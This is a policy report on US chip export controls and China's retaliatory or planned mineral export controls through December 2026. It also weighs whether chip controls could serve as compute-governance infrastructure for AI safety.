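# China's export controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium, and what they mean for chip controls as AI safety infrastructure

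## What are the two sets of chokepoints, and what have they to do with AI safety?

The United States and China each restrict the other's access to goods needed for advanced computing. The United States and its allies design the most capable chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and build most of the machines that make them. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted the sale of both to China. China refines most of the minor metals and rare earths (a group of seventeen metallic elements) used in electronics, magnets and weapons. Since 2023, it has increasingly restricted their export, mostly in response to American measures. As of October 2026, several measures on both sides are suspended under the Busan truce, an understanding the two governments reached on 30 October 2025 and have since extended into January 2027.

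The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) compares China's upstream position in raw and refined materials to a dam, and the American downstream position in technology and intellectual property to a fortress. During the Cold War, neither superpower could have done much harm with such chokepoints, because the American and Soviet economies had few ties. The American and Chinese economies remain deeply entangled, which is why the paper uses the phrase "mutually assured disruption".

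### Chokepoints at both ends of the chain

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that one country dominates and that others cannot quickly replace. Both conditions matter. Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, a type of equipment for chip factories, but Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to an online database of the chip supply chain, that the technology is fairly simple and that the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make it. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips, is much harder to replace because one Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines. A counter-chokepoint is a chokepoint that a country uses in response to another country's use of its own. In this report, the chokepoint is US-controlled chips and the counter-chokepoint is Chinese minerals.

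On the mineral side, China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Gallium compounds are used in specialised chips, lasers and LEDs. The United States has recovered no primary gallium since 1987. The USGS sheet *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists China as the leading producer of germanium, a metal important for fibre optics and infrared lenses, but gives no share because most producers do not publish their output.

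The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives slightly different figures for rare earths. Its outlook puts China above 90% of global supply, while its *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) shows the top refiner's share falling from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, after new output in the United States and Malaysia. The second figure is safer to use because it is tied to specific years. China's lead extends well beyond these metals. According to Engineering News' *Lack of geographic diversification in critical minerals supply a cause for concern*, China was the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals in an earlier IEA outlook, with an average share of about 70%.

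| Stage or material | Dominant supplier | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | United States | 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Plasma deposition tools, which lay thin films on a wafer | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US) | 91% (about 2021) | Lin |
| Tools that coat wafers before lithography | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% (about 2021) | Lin |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Lin |
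| Primary gallium | China | 99% (2025) | Schnebele |
| Refined rare earths | China | 85% (2025) | IEA |
| Germanium | China | largest producer, share unknown | Tolcin |

The United States needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate in using its chokepoints, whereas China's all lie within its own jurisdiction. The sums of money involved also differ enormously. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal in 2025 were worth about $15 million, which is trivial compared with the value of the industries that use it.

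### Why a licence is finer than a ban

Almost everything in dispute is a dual-use item, meaning a good, material or technology with both civilian and military uses. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first large US chip rule, gives chipmaking equipment as an example, since the same machines can make circuits for health care and transport or for weapons. The rule was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Gallium is also dual-use, since it goes into ordinary LEDs and its compounds have no effective substitute in many defence applications.

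A government that wants to stop only the military use has to find out who will receive a shipment and what for. It usually requires an export licence, a permission for a shipment that officials can grant, delay, limit or refuse. Unlike a ban, licensing lets officials approve sales to a lamp maker and refuse them to an arms manufacturer, or delay applications during a negotiation and clear them afterwards, without changing the published rule.

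Licensing also gives China information. When it began to license gallium exports in 2023, every shipment needed a committed end use, and the USGS's *Gallium* (2025) records that this made it difficult to rebuild stocks abroad. The Carnegie Endowment adds that Chinese officials used the early mineral licences to measure outflows and the effect on industry before they banned sales to the United States in December 2024. Licensing also suits a country that wants to keep its chokepoint, because customers have less reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere when licences usually arrive, even if late, than when exports are banned.

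### The US chip controls, 2022 to 2024

The American controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced licence requirements for exports to China of high-performance computing chips and computers containing them, items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for factories that make advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines advanced chips as logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, DRAM working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and NAND storage memory with 128 layers or more. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such factories. Applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while BIS said it would decide those for multinationals' plants in China case by case.

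The stated reasons were military and humanitarian. The rule lists nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of citizens. According to the rule, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian research to the defence industry, makes it hard for an exporter to tell which goods have a military destination. BIS therefore required a licence for help to advanced chip factories even where the exporter could not determine the precise end use. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay critical of the controls, Triolo argues that the 16-nanometre threshold was badly chosen. He says nobody in the industry considered 16 nanometres advanced even in 2022, when the leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5.

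Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, responded with modified versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed within the limits. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts about 790,000 of them in China. The 2022 test had included interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, but BIS dropped that criterion on 17 October 2023.

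The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the new test. A chip needs a licence if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a limit on "performance density", roughly its processing power per unit of area. The density limit stops customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips that together equal a restricted one, a workaround described in the law firm Hughes Hubbard's briefing, *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. Exporters could still ship some chips just below the threshold by notifying officials, who had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

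The 2023 update also extended the controls to the other 21 countries under a US arms embargo and to Macau. It covered deliveries anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in any of these places. BIS gave the same military reasons as before and added that it wanted to close loopholes.

The package of 2 December 2024 aimed to restrict China's ability to make its own chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it covered 24 types of manufacturing equipment, 3 types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US register of parties subject to special licence requirements. The memory control may have mattered most for AI. A frontier AI chip needs an advanced logic die, stacks of high-bandwidth memory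 and a packaging process that joins them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory by value and about the same share of the packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Memory and packaging were therefore the scarce inputs.

The same package extended US export controls to more goods made abroad. It added two foreign direct product rules, which apply a country's export controls to foreign goods made with its technology. It also changed the de minimis rule, which applies those controls to foreign goods containing more than a set share of controlled content. For certain chipmaking tools, any amount of US-origin circuitry was now enough.

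BIS gave two objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair China's domestic chip industry. In explaining them, it said that advanced models might lower the barrier to making cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is the reason in these announcements that comes closest to the worries of AI safety researchers, but it concerns what China might do, and nothing in the three rounds limits what an American company may train at home.

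### From keeping chips from a rival to limiting dangerous AI

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Because it remains unsolved, some researchers want a way to monitor, slow or halt the development of the most powerful systems. One way is compute governance, which oversees or limits AI development through the chips and data centres that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute governance does not make systems aligned, but it appeals to these researchers because officials can count chips, register them and stop them at a border. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, whereas software can be copied across borders at no cost.

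The United States already has a chip-control system. Its export rules, licences, customer checks and reporting duties govern who may obtain or rent advanced AI chips. This report examines the claim that the system, built to keep chips from a rival, could also be used to monitor or limit dangerous AI development anywhere. That would make it safety infrastructure, meaning lasting rules and technical means for that purpose.

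Belfield makes the case most directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He sees the October 2022 controls as the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips and wants to develop them into a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that made and kept a verifiable commitment to safe and secure practices could buy large numbers of advanced chips. Access would therefore depend on conduct rather than largely on nationality, as it does now. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a multilateral body set the limits and each country enforce them, following the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on dual-use goods. The 2022 rule left some room for a multilateral approach, because BIS called its new chip control unilateral and committed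 to replacing it if a relevant multilateral regime adopted its own controls.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how Washington could first require secure, verifiable chips in certain foreign data centres as a condition of export. Later, perhaps after a serious AI accident, governments might agree that nobody should start a training run above a set number of calculations without international approval. The equipment already in place for export control could then help verify the agreement. To prepare earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends tracking chips now, studying smuggling routes and developing ways to confirm where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing.

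Using chip export controls for AI safety has two problems even apart from China's own controls. First, the existing system does less than these plans need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on being able to check end use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop customers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud, but provide no means of doing so. Second, the controls and the safety plans have different purposes. The CSIS paper interprets chip controls as half of a strategy to make the United States the first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. The other half is expanding American compute. A government in such a race has little reason to accept the limits it imposes on its opponent.

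### Three ways the claim could fail

A scheme that relies on location checks or secure logging in new chips needs factories to keep producing those chips. The factories need materials that China refines, so the chip supply could break down. A long interruption would leave governments with fewer chips to grant or withhold, and buyers would take whatever hardware they could find, with or without safeguards. The shortage might slow AI development for a time, but it would do so regardless of which projects were dangerous.

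The system could fail because it depends on bargaining, even if every factory ran normally. Licences are flexible, which makes them useful to negotiators as well as officials, since a government can always offer to issue more. In November 2025, as Schnebele records, China lifted its ban on gallium exports to the United States for one year. The United States has suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on a listed company to firms it owns by half or more. Triolo calls the result a "two-way leverage contest". A safety limit that one side can trade away for magnets will not last long. Bargaining need not work against safety, however. Belfield's agreement is a bargain that offers chips as a reward for good conduct, and whether it protects safety depends on whether its safety terms survive the next dispute over something else.

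The remaining danger is that China could refuse to take part in anything that depends on controls designed against it. Even ordinary enforcement needs some help from Beijing, because American officials cannot inspect a Chinese customer's premises without it. Under the policy of October 2022, if a government fails to arrange a check within 60 days, BIS puts the company on a list of unverified parties, and a further 60-day process can move it to the Entity List. This punishes the company but doesn't reveal where the chips are. Triolo adds that the controls have reduced what Americans can see, since they forced American firms to withdraw staff from Chinese chip factories.

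Verifying an AI agreement would require far more access. Harithas, reasoning as a Chinese planner might, suggests that China could hide large computing clusters among aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, and that Washington might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. This is conjecture, but inspectors would have to rule it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers shared export controls, with licences issued by an international authority, and finds it difficult to design them to survive a member's later withdrawal. The plan in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would probably require monitoring all relevant chip factories. Some of those are in China, where, according to Triolo, American controls have sped up the growth of a domestic industry.

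## What has China restricted since 2023, and in answer to what?

China began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first large American chip rule. Since then it has announced controls on antimony, graphite, twelve rare earths, five other metals and the technology for processing rare earths. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued most of these controls as numbered announcements, and they are usually cited by number.

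Western newspapers tend to call the measures retaliation, while Chinese officials usually describe them as ordinary regulation. The difference matters for chip controls. China may drop a measure it adopted only in response to an American act once Washington withdraws that act, but it will probably keep a measure that is part of a permanent licensing system, whatever Washington concedes.

### The dispute with Japan in 2010

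The usual precedent for these controls dates from 2010. Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China then suspended rare earth exports to Japan, according to *China’s Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The suspension was short and informal. Chinese officials denied at the time that they had ordered one, and no published order shows how far it went.

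An informal stoppage is easy to deny, but a government that denies ordering one can hardly offer to suspend it in negotiations. China's other instrument in those years was the export quota, which it defended partly as conservation. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the rare earth quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014, and China dropped them the next year. China justifies its controls since 2023 on grounds of national security and non-proliferation, where trade law gives governments more room. It also publishes them with numbered clauses and starting dates, so negotiators can bargain over them piece by piece.

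### The sequence since 2023

The table sets each Chinese measure beside the last major American act before it. The intervals run from one announcement to the other.

| Announced | Chinese measure | Last major US act before it | Days between | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, from 1 August | First large chip rule, 7 October 2022 | 269 | In force |
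| 20 October 2023 | Licences for certain graphite items, from 1 December | Chip rule update, 17 October 2023 | 3 | In force |
| 21 December 2023 | Export ban on rare earth processing and magnet-making technology | Chip rule update, 17 October 2023 | 65 | Not suspended |
| 15 August 2024 | Licences for antimony, from 15 September | Tariff increases, 14 May 2024 | 93 | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | Announcement 46, clause 1: no dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses | Chip package, 2 December 2024 | 1 | In force |
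| 3 December 2024 | Announcement 46, clause 2: no gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the US; stricter checks on graphite | Chip package, 2 December 2024 | 1 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| 4 February 2025 | Announcement 10: licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium items | 10% tariff, ordered 1 February 2025 | 3 | Not suspended |
| 4 April 2025 | Announcement 18: licences for seven rare earths | 34% tariff, 2 April 2025 | 2 | In force |
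| 9 October 2025 | Six announcements on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials | Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | 10 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| 22 June 2026 | No dual-use exports to ten US organisations | Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, 8 June 2026 | 14 | Not suspended |

China has used its mineral controls to answer much more than chip controls. Among the American acts in the third column, chip rules came before the graphite licences and Announcement 46, general tariffs on Chinese goods came before the two measures of early 2025, and a Pentagon list of companies came before the listing of June 2026. China would probably still have issued Announcement 18 if Washington had raised only its tariffs in the spring of 2025 and left its chip rules alone.

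In 2025 the United States took trade measures against China so often that almost any Chinese announcement would have followed one within a few weeks. So a gap of one to three days between a US measure and a Chinese one is better evidence of a response than a gap of ten or fourteen days.

Long gaps in the table can also mislead. MOFCOM announced the gallium and germanium licences 269 days after the first chip rule, but only three days after the Netherlands, home of ASML, published new licence requirements for chipmaking machines on 30 June 2023. The chip rule update of October 2023 cannot have prompted the ban on processing technology, because Chinese officials had put a draft of the ban out for comment in December 2022.

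### Announcement 46

Announcement 46 was the first of the mineral measures aimed at a single country. It has two clauses, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The first prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. Under the second, China "in principle" does not permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and officials examine the end users and end uses of graphite more strictly. Superhard materials are synthetic diamonds and similar products used for cutting and grinding.

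The words "in principle" allow MOFCOM to make exceptions. The announcement also applies outside China, so anyone in any country who passes the listed Chinese goods to an American organisation in breach of the two clauses is liable under Chinese law. In Beijing's view, a European trader who bought Chinese gallium under an ordinary licence could not lawfully resell it to a customer in Texas.

Announcement 46 came one day after the American chip package of 2 December 2024. The text names the United States as the destination and cites national security and non-proliferation as its purposes, but it mentions no American act. Chinese officials were more open at the time, complaining of American "abuse of export control measures" and unilateral sanctions on Chinese companies. Their words are quoted in The New American's *China Bans Export of Dual-use Metals to U.S. in Response to Sanctions*, which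 comes from a partisan magazine and is used here only for those quotations. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the ban retaliation for the Biden administration's chip curbs without qualification.

The restrictions on the United States also came two days after China's new regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December 2024, as Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, noted. The regulations allow MOFCOM to rate destination countries by risk. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, MOFCOM may also prohibit exports of particular items to particular countries, companies or people, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024). Beijing set that start date weeks before it could have known when the American package would come,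 but the regulations' first prominent use, against the United States and within a day of new chip controls, is hard to explain except as a response to those controls.

### The measures of 2025

On 4 February 2025, China's Announcement 10 added export licence requirements for items related to tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium. Announcement 18, issued on 4 April, has had much greater consequences. It covers seven of the heavier rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Terbium and dysprosium are used in the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

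The official English text, MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025 of The Ministry of Commerce* (2025), lists the controlled forms of each element, including the metal, its alloys, oxides and compounds, and "targets", the plates and tubes that manufacturers use to deposit thin films. For samarium, terbium and dysprosium, the controls also cover finished permanent magnets. Exporters must obtain a licence and state on the customs declaration whether the goods are controlled. If customs officers doubt the declaration, they hold the shipment while they ask questions. The announcement took effect the day it was published.

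The rule requires a licence for exports to any country, so it is milder than Announcement 46 but applies more widely. American buyers may apply, but German and Korean buyers now have to apply too. The text mentions no country and gives the usual two reasons, national security and non-proliferation. On the same day, however, China imposed a 34% tariff that it openly presented as a reply to President Trump's 34% tariff.

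The package of 9 October 2025 was the largest. According to the American law firm Pillsbury (2025), its six announcements added controls on five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), rare earth processing equipment, battery and graphite materials, synthetic diamond, and rare earth technology, including help that Chinese citizens give to foreign producers. Announcement 61 also extended Chinese licensing to certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips.

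Accounts of what prompted the October package differ. Pillsbury suggests that China may have been responding to the Affiliates Rule, which Washington had announced ten days earlier, and to new Entity List entries. The RSIS commentary cites calls by American lawmakers for broader controls on chipmaking equipment, and adds that the package gave Beijing something to bargain with before Presidents Xi and Trump met on 30 October. The two accounts are compatible, but the second better explains why China announced so much at once. Four of the six announcements were not due to take effect until 8 November, which left time for a deal.

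### The truce and its extensions

The day after the Busan meeting, MOFCOM announced the two sides' concessions together. According to the press release, which Pillsbury quotes, the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year and China would suspend its 9 October measures for the same period. This is the clearest official link between those measures and a US action, and China made it while agreeing to suspend them.

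Announcement 70 of 7 November 2025 (MOFCOM, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号*, 2025) suspended the six October announcements until 10 November 2026, in a single sentence that gives no reason. Two days later, Announcement 72 suspended clause 2 of Announcement 46 until 27 November 2026.

MOFCOM's mineral announcements do not mention American acts, though the ministry has named them elsewhere. On 10 November 2025 it suspended countermeasures against five American-linked subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder. MOFCOM's *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries* (2025) opens by noting that the United States had suspended its measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding on the same day. Beijing seems to want its export controls to look like regulation even when it trades them for concessions, perhaps because a security measure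 is harder to defend as such when it openly depends on a trade deal.

The two governments also described the deal differently. Pillsbury reports that a White House fact sheet of 1 November 2025 promised general Chinese licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, for the benefit of American users and their suppliers. The Chinese announcements after the summit did not mention these licences. The RSIS commentary records a first batch of streamlined rare earth licences in December 2025, for the carmaker Ford. On 6 November 2026, however, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng that China should carry out its Busan promises in full and at once, according to *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

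China extended the suspension of the October package to 10 January 2027, three days after that call and one day before the package would have come back into force. The notice gave no other details, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of clause 2 of Announcement 46 to 27 January 2027.

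The presidents met again in Shenzhen between the two notices, but relations were not otherwise improving. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that Washington had tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres days before the summit, and that MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures. China extended the mineral suspension anyway. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a further 20% tariff on China, and a MOFCOM spokesman replied the next day that China reserved the right to take "necessary measures", as VOA (2026), the American public broadcaster, reported.

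Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the November extension a sign of goodwill in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that it concedes little. It extends a pause in US-specific restrictions by two months and leaves the rest of the control system unchanged.

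### The June 2026 listing

On 22 June 2026, during the truce, MOFCOM banned exports of all dual-use items to ten American organisations. Two of them are central to American hopes of replacing Chinese supply. MP Materials operates the only active rare earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth is building a magnet factory in Oklahoma. The other eight are mostly military suppliers, including Oshkosh Defense, L3Harris Maritime Services and the drone maker Teal Drones. The finance ministry separately barred Chinese government buyers from buying the products of 46 American companies.

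Here the ministry said explicitly that it was responding to the American government's "malicious practice", according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, identifies this practice as the Pentagon's designation of leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. The Pentagon keeps a list of such companies under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. Its update of 8 June added 80 parent companies and 188 affiliates, according to *China Hits Back*, an analysis by the Chinese trade publisher Shanghai Metals Market. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

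The same analysis also cites a broader cause, American abuse of export controls and disruption of supply chains, and calls the listing a "long-planned institutional response". Its evidence for a long plan is thin. The legal power had existed for years, but the analysis dates the trigger to 8 June, and the Chinese measure copies the form of the American one, a list of companies with supposed military links. George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Reuters that the listing was a "proportional response" to the Pentagon's list.

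Chen also thought the effect would be largely symbolic, because most of the ten do little business in China. Shanghai Metals Market agrees about the effect on Chinese exports but expects real harm to the two rare earth companies, which would lose Chinese processing chemicals and technical help. Like Announcement 46, the ban covers transfers by anyone in any country, so the companies cannot order through a foreign dealer instead.

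### What applies in December 2026

In December 2026, an American company can buy Chinese gallium, germanium or antimony only with a licence. According to UDN, applications go through the ordinary procedure of the dual-use regulations, without the presumption of refusal. Clause 1 of Announcement 46 still forbids sales to military users or for military use. Neither of the November extensions lifted the ban on the ten organisations listed in June.

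China has suspended its controls on five rare earths and the rules that came with them, but its April 2025 controls on seven others, set out in Announcement 18, still apply to customers everywhere. Global Rift's newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that exporters still need case-by-case licences for dysprosium and terbium, two of the seven. Short news reports sometimes wrongly suggest that China has suspended all its rare earth controls.

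If nobody acts, the October 2025 controls will return after 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce also expires. China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would return seventeen days later. MOFCOM would not need to draft new rules, because the existing ones are only suspended.

China has kept expanding its export control system during the truce. On 24 June 2026 MOFCOM announced a hotline and website for reporting illegal exports of strategic minerals, open from 1 July, with possible rewards for informants who give their names. Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026) lists smuggling through third countries among the offences. On 30 November the ministry extended export licensing to certain robots, robot joints and robot software from 29 December, according to UA.News' *China to restrict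 exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica.

### Retaliation or a longer plan?

The case that China planned its export controls begins well before the chip war. Its Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020, after more than three years of drafting. MOFCOM published draft regulations for dual-use items in April 2022, six months before the first large American chip rule. The final version appeared on 19 October 2024, according to *China Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items Enter into Force*, which Zhao and Jin (2024) wrote for a Chinese law firm.

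In November 2024, China merged items scattered across older rules on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile exports into a single control list. In a question-and-answer text reproduced in ChemRadar's *商务部解答《中华人民共和国两用物项出口管制清单》* (2024), the commerce ministry said that the list held only about 700 items, clearly fewer than other major countries' lists, and that the merger did not change what China controlled. This was administrative work that would have been useful to Beijing even without a dispute with Washington. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) makes the official case, citing Ding Rijia, a professor at a mining university in Beijing, who sees controls spreading from products to technology and equipment wherever security risks arise along the supply chain.

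China's permanent export control system also allows for retaliation. Article 48 of the 2020 law lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security or interests. China therefore expected in 2020 to use export controls in answer to other countries' controls.

China published Announcement 18 two days after the American tariff. It covers seven elements, each with its own control numbers in the new list and many customs codes, so officials had probably drafted it already and timed its publication to answer the tariff. The same is probably true of the six announcements of October 2025. This is an inference from the texts, since the ministry does not publish its drafting history.

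On that reading, "retaliation" fits some measures much better than others. It fits the June 2026 listing, which the ministry called a response, and clause 2 of Announcement 46, which came one day after the US action and had a single target. It fits the October package somewhat less certainly, though Beijing later traded that package for relief from the Affiliates Rule. For the graphite licences and the two measures of early 2025, the case for retaliation rests on timing alone. The case is weakest for antimony and the ban on processing technology.

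In the RSIS commentary, Xing and Hu similarly argue that Beijing designed the controls as an instrument it can tighten and loosen, and that it does so cautiously for fear of driving customers to other suppliers. Rare earth exports fell in May 2025 and recovered in June after talks in London, and they attribute the swing partly to officials slowing and then speeding up approvals. The monthly figures are weak support for the argument, as Xing and Hu partly concede, because exporters were also learning a new procedure in those months.

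China's controls also affect countries other than the United States, so retaliation against Washington does not fully explain them. Global Times reports that MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on a watch list in February 2026 because it could not verify who used their purchases or for what. European buyers need licences under Announcement 18, although they had no part in the American tariff. In October 2026, a ministry spokesman offered to keep easing approval of their applications and hoped that Europe would help with licences for Chinese companies in return (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026).

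China's concessions in November 2025 are perhaps better evidence of its motives than its statements. It suspended the ban aimed at American buyers and the October package, but kept every general licensing requirement, including Announcement 18, which it had introduced two days after a US tariff. China may be holding Announcement 18 back for a larger concession. But the announcement is still in force twenty months and several summits later, and an American negotiator who offered to relax chip controls in exchange for minerals should expect quicker licences at best, not an end to licensing.

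## How would the October 2025 rules have reached chips made outside China?

The Chinese licences in force in December 2026 apply mainly when goods leave China. Announcement 61 of 9 October 2025 would also have required a company in Japan, for example, to get MOFCOM's permission before selling certain Japanese-made goods to a customer in the Netherlands. Announcement 62, issued the same day, controlled the technology for mining and refining rare earths and making magnets from them. MOFCOM has suspended both until 10 January 2027.

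As worded, Announcement 61 would not have required a Chinese licence for a finished chip, though many early reports treated it as a claim over all advanced chips. The rule would have affected chip factories through their supplies, namely the magnets inside machines and the sputtering targets used to deposit thin films.

### Content, technology and origin

Announcement 61 could apply to foreign sellers because of what their goods contained, how the goods were made or where they came from. Part 1 of its annex lists 13 metals, alloys and oxides of the seven rare earths that Announcement 18 already controlled. Part 2 lists products: samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets with terbium or dysprosium, parts containing such magnets, and sputtering targets.

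The content rule covers foreign-made products in Part 2 if Chinese materials from Part 1 account for 0.1% or more of their value. The technology rule has no minimum share and covers anything in the annex that a foreign company makes with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. CSET's English translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), wrongly adds that the rare earths must also be Chinese, a condition that does not appear in MOFCOM's original, *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号 公布对境外相关稀土物项实施出口管制的决定* (2025). A magnet made in Vietnam from Australian ore would therefore have needed a licence if the factory used Chinese magnet-making technology.

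The origin rule covers Chinese-made goods listed in the annex when they are re-exported from one foreign country to another. It took effect immediately and stayed in force for about four weeks, until the suspension. The content and technology rules were due to start on 1 December 2025, after the suspension began, so they have never applied.

All of this has models in American law, as Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, shows clause by clause.

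| Legal technique | Announcement 61 | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis rule (content) | Listed Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% or more of a listed product | Controlled US content above 25% of value for most destinations, above 10% for a few such as Iran and North Korea, and any amount for certain chipmaking tools |
| Foreign direct product rule (technology) | Listed goods made with Chinese rare earth technology; no minimum share | Goods made directly with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on it; no minimum share |
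| Re-export (origin) | Listed goods of Chinese origin, anywhere | Goods of US origin, anywhere |
| 50% rule (ownership) | Refusal in principle for firms that a listed company owns by 50% or more | Affiliates Rule: a listed company's restrictions extend to firms it owns by 50% or more (suspended) |

China's 0.1% threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one. This comparison makes the American rule look slightly less far-reaching than it is, because that rule applies to thousands of kinds of goods, while the Chinese annex fits on one page. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* points out that Article 49 of China's 2024 dual-use regulations, the legal basis for all three rules, sets no minimum content. MOFCOM chose the 0.1% figure and could easily change it by issuing a new announcement.

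The Chinese technology rule is narrower than the American rule it was modeled on. The American rule also covers goods from a foreign plant whose main equipment is a product of US technology, which is how Washington controls chips made abroad on American machines. Announcement 61 has no such clause, so it apparently would not have covered a foreign magnet factory that bought Chinese furnaces but used its own process.

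Under the 50% rule, MOFCOM would in principle have refused licences for sales to companies on its export control list or watch list, and to any firm they owned by half or more. White & Case reads the rule as applying only to the goods in Announcement 61, and notes that China had not published a watch list at the time. An exporter could therefore have been dealing with a subsidiary of a company on the watch list with no way of finding out.

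### Who would have got a licence

Under Announcement 61, MOFCOM would sort applications by end user and end use. It would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, exports for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, and exports that might serve a military purpose or raise military potential. Exports for emergency medicine and disaster relief would need no licence, only an email to MOFCOM within ten working days of the shipment. Most other applications would go through ordinary review.

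Advanced computing has a category of its own, with case-by-case review for four end uses:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below;
- developing or making memory chips with 256 layers or more;
- making the production equipment, test equipment and materials for such chips;
- developing AI with potential military uses.

The 14-nanometre threshold matches the American rule of October 2022. The memory threshold is 256 layers, twice the American one. Layer counts this high describe NAND storage, so the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips seems to fall outside the category. Exports used to make that memory would still need an ordinary licence if the goods were in the annex.

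The AI category has no technical threshold. Almost any general-purpose model has some potential military use, so the official handling each application would have decided whether the category applied. But AI developers seldom import magnets or sputtering targets themselves, so the category would have mattered mostly to their equipment suppliers.

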